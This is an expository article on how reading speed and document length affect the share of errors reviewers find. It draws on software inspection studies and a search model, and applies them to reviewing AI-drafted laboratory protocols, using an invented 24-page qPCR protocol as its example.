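# How Review Time and Protocol Length Affect the Errors Reviewers Find

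## Protocols, inspections and how missed errors are counted

In a technical review, people read a document to find errors before anyone acts on it. Software engineers have measured technical review since the 1970s and have never found a way to make it catch every error. Reviewers tend to find a smaller share of the errors when they read faster, when the document is longer and when they are tired. Most of the evidence comes from software, with some from medicine and research on sustained attention. The problem has become pressing in biology, where language models now write laboratory instructions much faster than scientists can read them carefully.

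In this research, an artifact is whatever is under review, such as a specification, a design, a piece of code or a set of laboratory instructions. A defect is an error in an artifact that someone should correct before use.

### What a protocol contains and who checks it

A laboratory protocol is a written set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment, with quantities, times, conditions and controls. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, analysed 530 protocols and drew up a checklist of 17 elements. Some are bibliographic, such as the title and version number. The elements that matter at the bench are the sample, the reagents and equipment, the recipes for solutions (with initial and final concentrations), and the numbered steps with their timing, critical points and places where the work can safely pause. Protocols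 are often vague on these points. In one that they quote, samples are stored "at room temperature" until digestion, with neither the temperature in degrees nor the time given.

Protocols can be long. *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* mentions a 90-step protocol for mapping where proteins bind to DNA, which uses more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. It also mentions protocols with hundreds of steps.

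Giraldo and her co-authors assign the checking to a "laboratory-validation scientist", who certifies that the description is clear and that other people can follow it. Before a first run, this means checking whether the quantities are plausible, the arithmetic works, the controls are there, and each step receives what it needs from the steps before it. The last check is probably the hardest. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols, and they point out that a correct change has to take account of earlier choices and later steps. A reviewer has to trace the same connections, usually without having made the choices.

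When a scientist spends several days writing a protocol, a colleague's two-hour read adds little to the total time. A language model can draft a protocol in minutes, but the read still takes two hours. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic cell-culture laboratory in which a human must approve every generated protocol before use. Its comparison of two drafting systems alone produced 376 protocols. Assuming a modest two hours each, reading them all would take 752 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks for one person. A laboratory can't safely skip the reading, because leading models often wrote incomplete or inconsistent protocols as of October 2025, according to *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025).

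### An invented example

The example here is an invented protocol for RNA extraction and quantitative PCR (qPCR), with 24 pages, 120 steps and 10 errors. The scientist extracts RNA from cells, converts it to DNA with the enzyme reverse transcriptase, and then runs qPCR, which copies a chosen DNA sequence repeatedly and uses the rising fluorescence to measure how much of it there was at the start. Four of the errors are described below because finding them takes different kinds of reading.

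- A wrong unit. One step has the scientist wash the purified RNA off a small filter column with 30 ml of water. The right amount is 30 µl, and the column holds less than 1 ml. Anyone who has used such a column can spot this from the one line.
- A wrong dilution. A series of tenfold dilutions has the scientist move 5 µl into 50 µl of water each time. That makes 55 µl, so each dilution is elevenfold, and after five transfers the sample is about 1.6 times more dilute than its label. The reviewer has to do the sum.
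- A missing control. The plate has no wells without reverse transcriptase, so the scientist can't tell whether leftover DNA from the cells produced some of the signal. No line in the protocol is wrong. The reviewer has to notice an absence.
- A conflict between two steps. In step 14 the scientist sets aside 20 µl of each cell lysate for a later measurement. Step 97 calls for 50 µl of that same reserve.

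Either volume in the last case is reasonable by itself. With five steps to a page, step 14 is on page 3 and step 97 is on page 20, so a reviewer will see the conflict only by remembering the first volume for 17 pages or by going back to look. This is a distant-dependency error, which a reviewer can see only by comparing two parts of an artifact that are far apart.

The other six errors need no description. The arithmetic depends on there being ten in total, a number that a real reviewer never knows.

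### From Fagan's inspections to pull requests

Systematic measurement of this kind of reading goes back to IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal review, called an inspection, with assigned roles, individual preparation, a meeting and recorded results. The article lists five operations, starting with an overview. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for managers and their technical staff, adds planning before the overview, which gives the following procedure.

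1. Planning: a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, chooses the participants (Fagan thought four people a good size), sets the dates and hands out the material.
2. Overview: the designer explains to the group what the material is for and how it works.
3. Preparation: each participant studies it alone, with checklists and a ranking of the kinds of error that recent inspections turned up.
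4. Meeting: a reader paraphrases the material piece by piece and the group looks for errors. The moderator notes the type and severity of each one, and the group does not go hunting for solutions.
5. Rework: the author corrects the errors.
6. Follow-up: the moderator checks that every issue has an answer. If rework has touched more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

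Fagan usually had the programmer who wrote the code read it aloud. The IBM manual gives the job to somebody else, on the grounds that a developer's interpretation can cover up an error. This seems right for protocols too, since an author who knows that the volume should be 30 µl may well say "microlitres" even if the page has a different unit.

Formal inspection is still used where failure has serious consequences. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* keeps nearly the same phases and applies them to requirements, plans, designs, code and test procedures. Test procedures are perhaps the closest thing in software to a laboratory protocol. The moderator works out the time needed from the amount of material. Inspectors report how long they prepared, and the moderator can postpone the meeting if they haven't prepared enough.

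Most software teams gave up inspection. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on inspection experiments, each inspection of some 300 to 350 lines takes about 20 person-hours, not counting setup and rework. *State of the Practice for Medical Imaging Software* (2024) attributes the move to lighter methods to that sort of inefficiency. Code review replaced inspection. In code review, colleagues read a proposed code change, usually a pull request on a site such as GitHub, before the project accepts it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) repeats Bacchelli and Bird's standard 2013 definition of code review as informal, tool-based and regular. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) adds that reviewers work separately and at their own times, and generally finish within hours to a day.

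Without the meeting, reviewers may not have missed many more errors. According to Kamalı and his co-authors, Votta found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing individually, which contradicts Fagan's earlier belief that the group found far more errors than people did while preparing. In one of the experiments on the slides, groups whose members read alone twice found more defects than groups that met, though they also raised more false alarms.

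Two other losses matter more to anyone studying missed errors. First, code review doesn't record preparation time, so researchers have to infer reading speed from timestamps and comments. Second, review comments often don't report defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that most of what reviewers write is style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent. That paper argues for handing code review to coding agents, so a poor picture of human reviewers helps its case, but the finding is much older than the argument.

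### What the basic measures mean

Review rate is the amount read per hour, in pages or lines of code. Someone who reads the 24-page protocol in three hours has a review rate of 8 pages an hour. Whether that is fast depends on the material. Fagan suggested starting from 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting for operating-system code. Teams at the insurer Aetna prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539 on a business program.

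Effectiveness is the share of the defects present that a review finds:

effectiveness = defects found ÷ defects present × 100%

Fagan called this "error detection efficiency". The term is easily confused with the number of defects found per hour, which is a different measure and can be fairly high even when a reviewer skims. An escaped defect is one that was present during review but that the reviewers missed.

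Found-defect density is the number of defects found per page or per thousand lines. It is the easiest of these measures to collect, because it needs no knowledge of what the reviewer missed. It is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a reviewer reads a 24-page protocol and reports three errors. Here are two states of the world that fit the report:

| | Fairly clean protocol, good review | Faulty protocol, poor review |
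|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 4 | 10 |
| Errors found | 3 | 3 |
| Found-defect density | 0.125 per page | 0.125 per page |
| Effectiveness | 75% | 30% |
| Escaped defects | 1 | 7 |

The number of errors found is the number present multiplied by the effectiveness. The reviewer's report gives only the number found, so a reader can't tell from it which column is correct.

The same problem affects comparisons between artifacts. In Fagan's example list of error-prone modules, inspectors found 4 errors in the 128 lines of Echo (31 per thousand) and 3 in the 195 lines of Delta (15 per thousand). Echo's rate is twice Delta's, but the modules could have started with nearly equal rates. If the Echo team found two thirds of the errors and the Delta team found one third, the modules started with 6 and 9 errors, or about 47 and 46 per thousand lines. Fagan said that the ranking holds if inspection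 effectiveness is fairly constant.

The *Family of Empirical Studies* slides describe a statistical model of 88 inspections at the telecommunications company Lucent that explained about half of the variation in defects found. The inputs, including the code and the reviewers, accounted for nearly all of that. How the company organised the teams accounted for about 2 percent.

Setting a target for the number of defects found doesn't help either. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, warn that a minimum tempts inspectors to find just enough defects to pass, whatever the state of the document.

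### Three ways to count what the reviewer missed

Calculating a review's effectiveness requires the number of defects present. The three ways to get this number all tend to make the review look more effective than it was.

One way to estimate how many errors a reviewer missed is to plant known errors and see how many the reviewer finds. Briand and his co-authors trace the idea to Mills, who proposed it for software testing at IBM in 1972. A reviewer who finds 80 percent of the planted errors is assumed to have found 80 percent of the real ones. This requires planted and real errors to be equally hard to find, and Musa, an authority on software reliability whom Briand cites, argued that planted ones are much easier. Say a colleague adds five errors to the example protocol, which already has ten, and the reviewer finds four of each kind. The laboratory would conclude that the four real errors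 were 80 percent of five and that one remained, when there were actually six left. Wrong units are easy to plant, but a convincing conflict between steps 14 and 97 takes work, so the planted errors will probably overrepresent those that reviewers catch anyway. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using documents that contain naturally occurring mistakes. Briand's data include a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 such defects.

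A second way is to wait and add the defects that turn up later to those the review found. Fagan did this for the Aetna program. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8 more, and six months of use turned up none. He divided 38 by 46 and reported that inspections had found 82 percent of the errors. But the total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If a reviewer finds four of the ten errors in the example protocol and bench work exposes three more, the calculation gives four out of seven, or 57 percent, instead of the true 40 percent. This problem may be worse for protocols than for programs. An impossible volume stops the work at once, but a run without the right control can finish normally and give plausible numbers. The calculation can also understate the share found, because a mistake that somebody introduces while making corrections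 will look like one the review missed.

The third way is to compare the lists of errors that two or more reviewers find independently in the same artifact. It requires no planted errors and no waiting. The more the lists overlap, the fewer errors probably remain. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch a second time. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and every reviewer is equally good, but real errors differ a lot. Both reviewers of the example protocol will likely catch the 30 ml of water, and both may miss the conflict between steps 14 and 97, so their agreement on the easy errors makes the protocol look cleaner than it is.

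Briand and his co-authors tested several versions of the estimate on requirements documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. Most versions gave estimates that were too low. With three inspectors, even the best version was typically off by more than 27 percent. With four or five, the versions that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error between 5 and 16 percent. They advise against using the method with fewer than four inspectors. Most laboratories are unlikely to have four people available to review one protocol.

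## How reading speed affects the errors found

A laboratory with only one or two people to review a protocol can still decide how long they spend on it. In factories and software, people who check faster tend to find a smaller share of the defects. The size of this drop varies a lot between studies, and most can't fully separate the effect of speed from other differences between fast and slow reviews.

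### A model of search

Search theory offers a simple formula for how the share of errors found grows with reading time:

effectiveness = A(1 − e^(−t/τ))

t is the number of minutes the reviewer spends on each page, and A is the share of errors the reviewer could recognise given unlimited time. τ (tau) is the number of minutes per page the reviewer needs to find about 63 percent of those errors. The constant e is about 2.718.

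The formula follows from assuming that the reviewer looks at random places on the page. Say a page has N places where an error could be, and each look takes the same time. A reviewer who doesn't remember where he has already looked has a 1 in N chance of finding a given error with each look. After n looks, the chance that he has missed it is (1 − 1/N)^n, which for large N is close to e^(−n/N). If n looks take time t and N looks take time τ, then n/N equals t/τ. The reviewer therefore finds the same fraction of the remaining errors in each extra minute, so the number found per minute keeps falling.

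The table applies the formula to the invented 24-page protocol with ten errors, using A = 1 and τ = 10 minutes. Both values are illustrative and are not based on measurements of people reading protocols.

| Minutes per page | Pages per hour | Time for the whole protocol | Effectiveness | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 8 hours | 86% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 hours | 63% | 6.3 |
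| 5 | 12 | 2 hours | 39% | 3.9 |
| 2.5 | 24 | 1 hour | 22% | 2.2 |

A reviewer finds 2.2 errors on average in a one-hour read. Extending the read from four hours to eight adds only 2.3. With these values, a reviewer who reads for two hours, as a busy colleague might agree to do, misses six errors out of ten.

More time doesn't help reviewers find errors they can't recognise. Someone who doesn't know that qPCR needs wells without reverse transcriptase won't notice that they are missing, even after a week with the protocol. If a reviewer can't recognise three of the ten errors, A is 0.7 and the reviewer finds 61 percent of the errors in the eight-hour read instead of 86 percent.

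The formula also gives every error the same τ, which is unrealistic. Suppose the wrong unit in the example (30 ml of water instead of 30 µl) has a τ of 2 minutes, and the wrong dilution, which the reviewer can find only by doing a calculation, has a τ of 30 minutes. A reviewer who speeds up from 20 minutes a page to 5 still has a 92 percent chance of finding the wrong unit, but the chance of finding the wrong dilution falls from 49 percent to 15 percent. A hurried reviewer may therefore report a reasonable number of errors but miss most of the ones that take work to find.

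Real reviewers don't look at random. With the same values of A and τ, a reviewer who goes through the page in order and never looks at the same place twice would find half the errors at 5 minutes a page and all of them at 10. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, which grew out of work for the US Navy on finding targets on workstation displays, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) both treat random search as a lower bound on people's performance and systematic search as an upper bound. The gap between the two shrinks as reading gets faster. At 2.5 minutes a page, the systematic reader finds 25 percent of the errors and the random reader finds 22 percent, so in this model a methodical technique can help a rushed reviewer only a little.

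A reviewer can read "5 µl into 50 µl" with full attention and not see that it makes an elevenfold dilution. Earlier versions of the Navy model assumed that people always detect a target when they look straight at it, which is a poor assumption for protocols.

### From factory inspection to documents

Colin Drury, who studied how people check manufactured goods, largely brought the model into inspection research. His paper *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which speed and accuracy traded off in similar ways, whatever the product. Theoretical models only partly explained the results. Drury wanted to know how fast inspectors should work, and therefore how many a factory needs.

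Drury's later *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975) split inspection into search and decision. In one experiment, inspectors searched sheets of flat glass for known defects. In another, they looked directly at a small round dot and judged whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury took the parameters of his model from these two experiments and used them to predict how inspectors would perform in the factory.

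A protocol reviewer likewise has to reach the step that has the error and then judge that the step is wrong. In the formula, time mostly helps the reviewer reach the step, and A depends mostly on what the reviewer knows. Checking a protocol probably involves much more judgement than checking glass, and some of that judgement takes time too, since the reviewer may have to do arithmetic or look up a concentration. The numbers from glass inspection don't apply to protocols, but the curve seems likely to have the same general shape, steep at first and then flattening.

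### Software reviews at measured speeds

The most careful software evidence comes from a training course, the Personal Software Process (PSP). Students, many of them working professionals, typically write ten programs and keep detailed records of their time and defects. From the seventh program on, they review their own designs and code before compiling. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. They found that review rate affected the share of defects removed even after they accounted for developer ability and other features of the process. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

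Those figures need something to compare them with. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, his doctoral dissertation, used closely related PSP data and gave the shares found on both sides of the limit:

| Review | Programming language | 200 lines an hour or slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | C | 67% | 48% |
| Design | C++ | 60% | 50% |
| Code | C | 53% | 42% |
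| Code | C++ | 55% | 44% |

The gap in C++ design reviews narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Paulk found no speed, including the limit, at which performance suddenly improved. In his regressions, each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with a 2 to 4 percentage point increase in effectiveness. Slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 adds five hours per thousand lines, so on this estimate it would add 10 to 20 points.

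These averages are a poor guide to any single review. Paulk's models explained only about 2 to 10 percent of the variation in effectiveness, even though they included ability, program size and writing time as well as speed. Many reviews found either every defect or none, probably because the programs were small. If a program has only one defect, a review can only score 0 or 100 percent.

Paulk also had data from two working projects, and their results differed. On a pilot project with five programmers, slower rates were associated with higher effectiveness in design reviews, design inspections and code reviews, but each comparison had only 11 to 14 modules. The other was a long-running project maintaining a high-reliability system. In its 162 code inspections, teams that exceeded the limit of 250 lines an hour found 72 percent of the defects, and teams that kept to it found 61 percent. That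 difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that slower reading finds more defects.

Paulk suggests that this project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one made little difference. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his measure, because any defects the other controls caught after a hasty inspection would have lowered that inspection's score. Perhaps the teams went faster through code that was easier to check. Paulk concludes that the message is consistent across all his data sets, but that overstates how well this one fits.

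Bell Laboratories had studied the question on a larger scale in the 1980s. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) combined data from several hundred code inspections with the results of later testing, and related the effort spent per thousand lines to the inspection's effectiveness. The test results make this study useful because they gave some idea of what the inspectors had missed. Bell Labs used the model to set guidelines for preparation effort and for the number of lines to inspect per hour.

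*Using Statistical Techniques to Improve the Code Inspection Process* (1989) drew on more than 900 inspections of software for the 5ESS, a telephone switch. It examined how much preparation inspectors needed, how fast they should go and the density of defects they found. That density alone can't show how effective the inspectors were. *Code Inspection Management Using Statistical Control Limits* (1987) has an identical abstract, so the two papers are best counted as one body of evidence.

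*Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspections* (Christenson, Huang and Lamperez, 1990) reports that with each new version of the 5ESS software, fewer coding errors per thousand lines turned up in later phases of work. But the project had also trained all its developers in inspection, and the paper describes control charts that tracked preparation effort, inspection time, the number of inspectors, the size of the code and the errors found. Reading speed was one of several things the managers were watching, and the improvement can't be attributed to it alone.

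The most explicit formula for software comes from Bob McCann of Lockheed Martin. In 2004, McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, gave a straight line for inspection effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 − 0.00075R

R is the preparation rate in lines per labour hour. The formula gives 93 percent at 100 lines an hour, 85 percent at 200 and 55 percent at 600. McCann needed the formula to work out which speed costs a project least, and a straight line is convenient for that.

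McCann's analysis is weaker as evidence about reviewers. His original data belonged to a private Lockheed Martin project, so he published simulated data with the same characteristics. The statistical threshold he quotes fits a sample of only eight or nine points. His equation also starts at 100 percent by construction, so in his equation a slow enough inspection always finds everything. It falls to zero at about 1,330 lines an hour, although someone skimming at that speed will still notice something. McCann says a curve would be more appropriate near either end.

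### Why the percentages differ

Slow PSP reviewers found a smaller share of the defects than some inspection teams that seem to have read several times faster:

| Source | Who reviewed | Speed | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemerer and Paulk, design | Developers, their own work | 200 lines an hour or less | Nearly two thirds |
| Kemerer and Paulk, code | Developers, their own work | 200 lines an hour or less | More than half |
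| McCann's line | Inspection teams | 200 lines per labour hour | 85% |
| Fagan, Aetna program | Inspection teams | 709 lines an hour in preparation | 82% |

This is partly because teams find more defects than individuals. If four people each find 53 percent of the defects, and one person finding a defect doesn't affect the chance that another does, together they find 95 percent. The true figure is lower because real reviewers tend to catch the same easy defects, but a team can still do well even if no member does well alone.

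The units may also differ. McCann divides the amount of code by labour hours, which seems to mean the total hours of everyone on the team. If so, four people who each prepare the same code at 709 lines an hour cover 177 lines per labour hour, and McCann's line gives 87 percent, close to Fagan's result for Aetna. If R is instead the speed of one person, the same line gives 47 percent. Anyone who uses a recommended reading speed from this literature should check whether it is per person or per labour hour.

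McCann and the PSP studies also count only the defects somebody eventually discovered, as Fagan did for Aetna. More thorough testing would therefore lower the figure for an equally good inspection.

These problems do little harm to a comparison of fast and slow reviews within one study. Suppose that a slow inspection finds 60 percent of the defects present, a fast one finds 40 percent, and later testing finds a quarter of the rest. The project would record detection rates of 86 percent for the slow inspection and 73 percent for the fast one. The slow inspection still ranks higher, as long as the later testing is equally thorough in both cases. But the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 13, so incomplete testing can lead a study to understate how much fast reading reduces detection.

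The PSP figures are also fairly consistent with each other. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), another study of PSP courses, reports that design reviews caught 53 percent of the defects developers introduced during design. That is between Paulk's figures for fast and slow design reviews, as expected for a mix of the two.

Organisations can also differ in how well they trade speed against accuracy. In *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry*, Drury argues that a person doing a given task becomes less accurate by going faster, but that a change to the system can improve both speed and accuracy. For some errors, a tool that displayed every volume in a protocol next to the capacity of its container would do so. A laboratory with the tool could read protocols faster than one without it and still miss fewer errors, though its reviewers would lose accuracy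 if they sped up further.

### NASA's re-analysis

Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, found a less clear result in a much larger set of inspections. They gathered data on 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects, including inspections of requirements, designs, code and test plans, to check whether NASA's recommendations from the early 1990s still held. One of these concerned the page rate, the number of pages covered per hour of the inspection meeting.

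The necessary data were available for 627 inspections. The slower inspections, which stayed within the recommended page rate, found 13.8 defects on average and took 15.3 person-hours. Those outside it found 6.5 and took 5.4 person-hours. The slower teams therefore spent nearly three times the effort and found about twice the defects, a diminishing return of the sort the search model predicts. Where the records distinguished major from minor defects, inspections within the recommended range found more major ones, but the difference for minor ones could have been due to chance.

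The split by date is less encouraging:

| Inspections | Within the recommended page rate | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 and earlier | 15.6 defects (115 inspections) | 7.4 defects (355 inspections) |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 defects (23 inspections) | 4.1 defects (134 inspections) |
| All | 13.8 defects (138 inspections) | 6.5 defects (489 inspections) |

All of the benefit comes from the older projects. Only 23 later inspections fell inside the range, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit among later projects. Still, the overall result doesn't support applying the recommendation to newer work.

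Even this is hard to interpret, because some NASA centres had entered the length of the meeting multiplied by the number of people in it. Page rate is pages divided by meeting length, so a one-hour meeting of five people that covered 20 pages would have gone into the analysis as 4 pages an hour instead of 20. Shull and Seaman corrected these entries and removed meeting lengths above four hours, a few of which had exceeded 50 hours. In their analysis the year before, the page-rate recommendation had seemed to work on newer projects as well, but it no longer did after the corrections and a change of statistical test.

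A meeting's page rate leaves out individual preparation, when reviewers find most of the defects, according to Votta. Some inspections outside the recommendation may also have been too slow rather than too fast. Shull and Seaman planned to separate the slow inspections from the fast ones wherever a recommendation had a lower limit.

Inspections within the range found 1.84 defects per page, against 0.30 outside it. This gap is bigger than the one in total defects, but it is unreliable because the page count is used to calculate both speed and defect density, so any error in the count pushes them in opposite directions. If a team reviews ten changed pages of a 300-page document and somebody records all 300, the inspection will seem much faster, and the defect density much lower, than they really were. The page-rate charts have an axis that runs to 1,000 pages an hour, which suggests that errors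 like this sometimes happened.

For inspections of spacecraft attitude (orientation) software, whether slower reading looks better depends on the measure used. Inspections within the recommended page rate found more than twice as many defects per page as faster ones (0.52 against 0.20) but fewer in total (2.6 against 4.1). The slower inspections presumably covered much shorter documents, so their higher defect density could come from careful reading or from some other difference between short and long documents.

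NASA recommended keeping inspection meetings under two hours, but the 36 inspections with longer meetings found an average of 23.6 defects, against 7.1 for the 644 with shorter ones. This difference doesn't establish that people inspect better after two hours. Some of the long meetings were probably several shorter ones added together. More material also takes longer to inspect and usually has more defects. Finding more defects also makes a meeting longer, because the team has to discuss and record each one.

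### Whether speed is the cause

The same problem affects any study that calculates speed from the total time of a review. Suppose that two people read the example protocol at the same 5 minutes a page, and each stops for 5 minutes to write up every error. One finds eight errors and takes 160 minutes, while the other finds three and takes 135. Their calculated speeds are 9 and 10.7 pages an hour, so slower reading appears to find more errors, even though the first reviewer took longer only because of the time spent writing up the extra errors.

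A faulty protocol gives a reviewer more to write up than a clean one, so it tends to produce both a slower review and a longer list of errors, even if the reviewer finds half the errors in each protocol. This skews studies that count defects more than studies that estimate effectiveness, which is the share of the existing errors that a reviewer finds. The NASA data don't include effectiveness, and neither does the comparison of reading speed with found-defect density in a well-known Cisco study described by CM Crossroads.

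Kemerer and Paulk measured effectiveness, the share of defects found, but a developer who finds a larger share still has more to write up, which slows the review. Controlling for ability doesn't remove this problem, because able reviewers also have to stop and take notes.

Slow readers may also be more conscientious, know the subject better or be less busy than fast readers. Kemerer and Paulk's controls help account for such differences, which is the main reason to give their study more weight than the others. Paulk's dissertation measured ability by the quality of the developer's first three programs. That probably reflects programming skill better than it reflects how carefully the developer reviewed a particular program.

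The material under review can bias a comparison of slow and fast reading in either direction. A manager may give the riskiest module to the best inspectors and allow them extra time, which makes slow reading look better than it is. Or reviewers may slow down because the material is confusing and still miss a lot, which makes slow reading look worse. A 2020 analysis of code review by Peter Rigby and others found a related pattern. Changes that nobody discussed in review tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and files with more earlier defects also tended to have more after release. A comparison that ignored the earlier defects would have made the lack of discussion look more harmful than it was.

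Statisticians can try to include such connections in a model, as Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) did in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, using more than 300 reviews at a large software organisation. But such a model can adjust only for what was measured, and nobody records how tired or interested the reviewer was.

When reviewers choose their own time, their expectations can affect both how long they spend and which errors they report. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people searched for defects and decided whether to reject what they found. They tended to stop after a whole number of passes over the item. They also became more or less ready to call something a defect depending on how likely defects were and what mistakes would cost. A reviewer who expects a protocol to be free of errors might similarly stop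 after one pass and accept doubtful steps. He would finish quickly and miss errors, but giving him another hour wouldn't change what he expected to find.

An experimenter can avoid most of these difficulties by setting the time. *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search* (Drury and Forsman, 1996) compared two ways of measuring how accuracy rises with time. The experimenter either fixed how long each search lasted or let people search until they had finished. Twelve practised subjects did both on computer-generated displays. Only one of fifteen comparisons showed a significant difference, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold.

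This is good evidence that time itself matters in visual search. When the experimenter decides how long people look, finding the target can't affect their viewing time, and careful people can't look for longer than careless ones. The close match also suggests that self-paced measurements aren't badly wrong, at least for simple targets and practised searchers. This may not hold for a 24-page protocol, because a reader has to understand the text as well as search it.

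For documents, an experimenter could give each reviewer two protocols of similar difficulty whose errors are already known, and randomly assign one a short time limit and the other a long one, say 5 and 20 minutes a page. This would allow each reviewer's results at the two speeds to be compared. Half the reviewers should start with the slow condition in case practice makes a difference. Reviewers would need to mark errors with a keystroke and write them up afterwards, so that writing didn't take time from reading. If the experimenter also recorded which errors each person found, he could see whether hurried reviewers miss mostly the difficult ones.

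Experiments on working teams are also possible. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) ran a long-term experiment with professional developers who were building a commercial product, but they compared inspection methods and did not vary reading speed. The best available estimate of the effect of reading speed in real documents is still the PSP estimate, a gap of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points between developers who kept to 200 lines an hour and those who went faster. An unknown part of that gap is due to the time it takes to deal with the errors found.

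## How length affects the errors found

A long document can make a review less effective in three ways. The reviewer may have less time for each page, may pay less attention to later pages than to earlier ones, and may face more errors that can be found only by comparing distant parts of the document. These problems have different remedies. For example, doubling the review time for a protocol that is twice as long keeps the time per page the same, but the parts the reviewer must compare are still far apart.

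Most studies of length don't separate these effects. Some, including the best known, can't even establish that reviewers missed a larger share of the defects in long artifacts than in short ones.

### Less time for each page

A reviewer who gets a longer document but no extra time has to read faster. In the table below, the reviewer has two hours for a protocol of any length. The figures come from the search model, with the same illustrative values as before (A = 1 and τ = 10 minutes) and the assumption that errors are as common as in the example protocol.

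| Pages | Minutes per page | Errors present | Errors found, on average | Effectiveness | Errors found per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 86% | 0.36 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| 24 | 5 | 10 | 3.9 | 39% | 0.16 |
| 48 | 2.5 | 20 | 4.4 | 22% | 0.09 |

As the protocol gets longer, the number of errors found rises towards five but never passes it, while the number of escaped errors rises from less than one to nearly 16. A laboratory that saw only the reviewer's lists would see between two and five errors each time and have no particular reason to worry.

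The time reviewers spent at Lucent's optical networking centre in Nuremberg depended surprisingly little on the length of what they reviewed. Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 reviews there, of which 145 were of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code. The median specification had 24 pages, the same as the example protocol, and the median piece of code had 1,450 lines. Most reviews involved three people, who usually spent a combined two to eight hours preparing.

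The researchers used path analysis to find out whether the number of defects found depended more on the size of the artifact or on the hours of preparation. Path analysis is a set of regressions that separates the direct effect of size from its indirect effect, which arises because reviewers spend more time preparing for a larger artifact and find more defects when they prepare more.

| Type of review | Effect of size on preparation | Effect of preparation on defects found | Direct effect of size on defects found | Total effect of size on defects found |
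|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Design | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Code | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the product of the first two columns. For specifications, this is 0.11 + 0.17 × 0.77, or 0.24. Preparation predicted the number of defects found better than size did in all three types of review, although the two were practically equal for designs.

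These coefficients are standardised, so they can't be read as exponents, even though the researchers took logarithms of size, preparation and defects. The 0.17 means that when the logarithm of size is one standard deviation higher, the logarithm of preparation is 0.17 standard deviations higher on average. The exponent would be 0.17 only if the two logarithms had the same standard deviation, in which case doubling the length of a specification would add about 12 percent to the preparation. If log preparation had twice the standard deviation of log size, the exponent would be 0.34, and doubling the length would add about 27 percent.

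Size is the only predictor of preparation in this model, so squaring each coefficient gives the share of the variation in preparation that size accounts for. Size accounts for about 3 percent of the variation for specifications, 8 percent for code and 24 percent for designs. The length of a specification was therefore a very poor predictor of how long its reviewers would spend on it.

Laitenberger and his co-authors also found that preparation rose less and less as artifacts got larger, which they suspect was due to tiredness. They call this a ceiling, although the type of curve they fitted keeps rising slowly. Longer artifacts tended to get less preparation per page.

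The Lucent study counts the defects reviewers found, not the share of all defects that they found. Its model also assumes that more preparation leads reviewers to find more defects, but the relationship probably exists partly because finding defects makes preparation take longer.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs robotic space missions for NASA, has data on material closer to protocols. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Kelly, Sherif and Hops studied 203 JPL inspections from 1987 to 1990. Only 34 were of code, and the rest covered requirements, designs, test plans and test procedures. The average inspection covered 35.4 pages, took about 28 hours of staff time and found about 17 defects, four of them major.

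Inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page. Speed could explain this, because JPL capped its inspection meetings at two hours. A team with 40 pages had to cover at least 20 pages an hour, while a team with 10 pages could cover 5 an hour. Kelly and his co-authors use the same chart to support separate claims about the pace of the meeting and the number of pages.

They conclude that inspecting more pages at once decreases the number of defects found, but the chart plots defects per page. The difference matters because, in the table at the start of this discussion, the reviewer finds fewer errors per page but more in total as the protocol gets longer.

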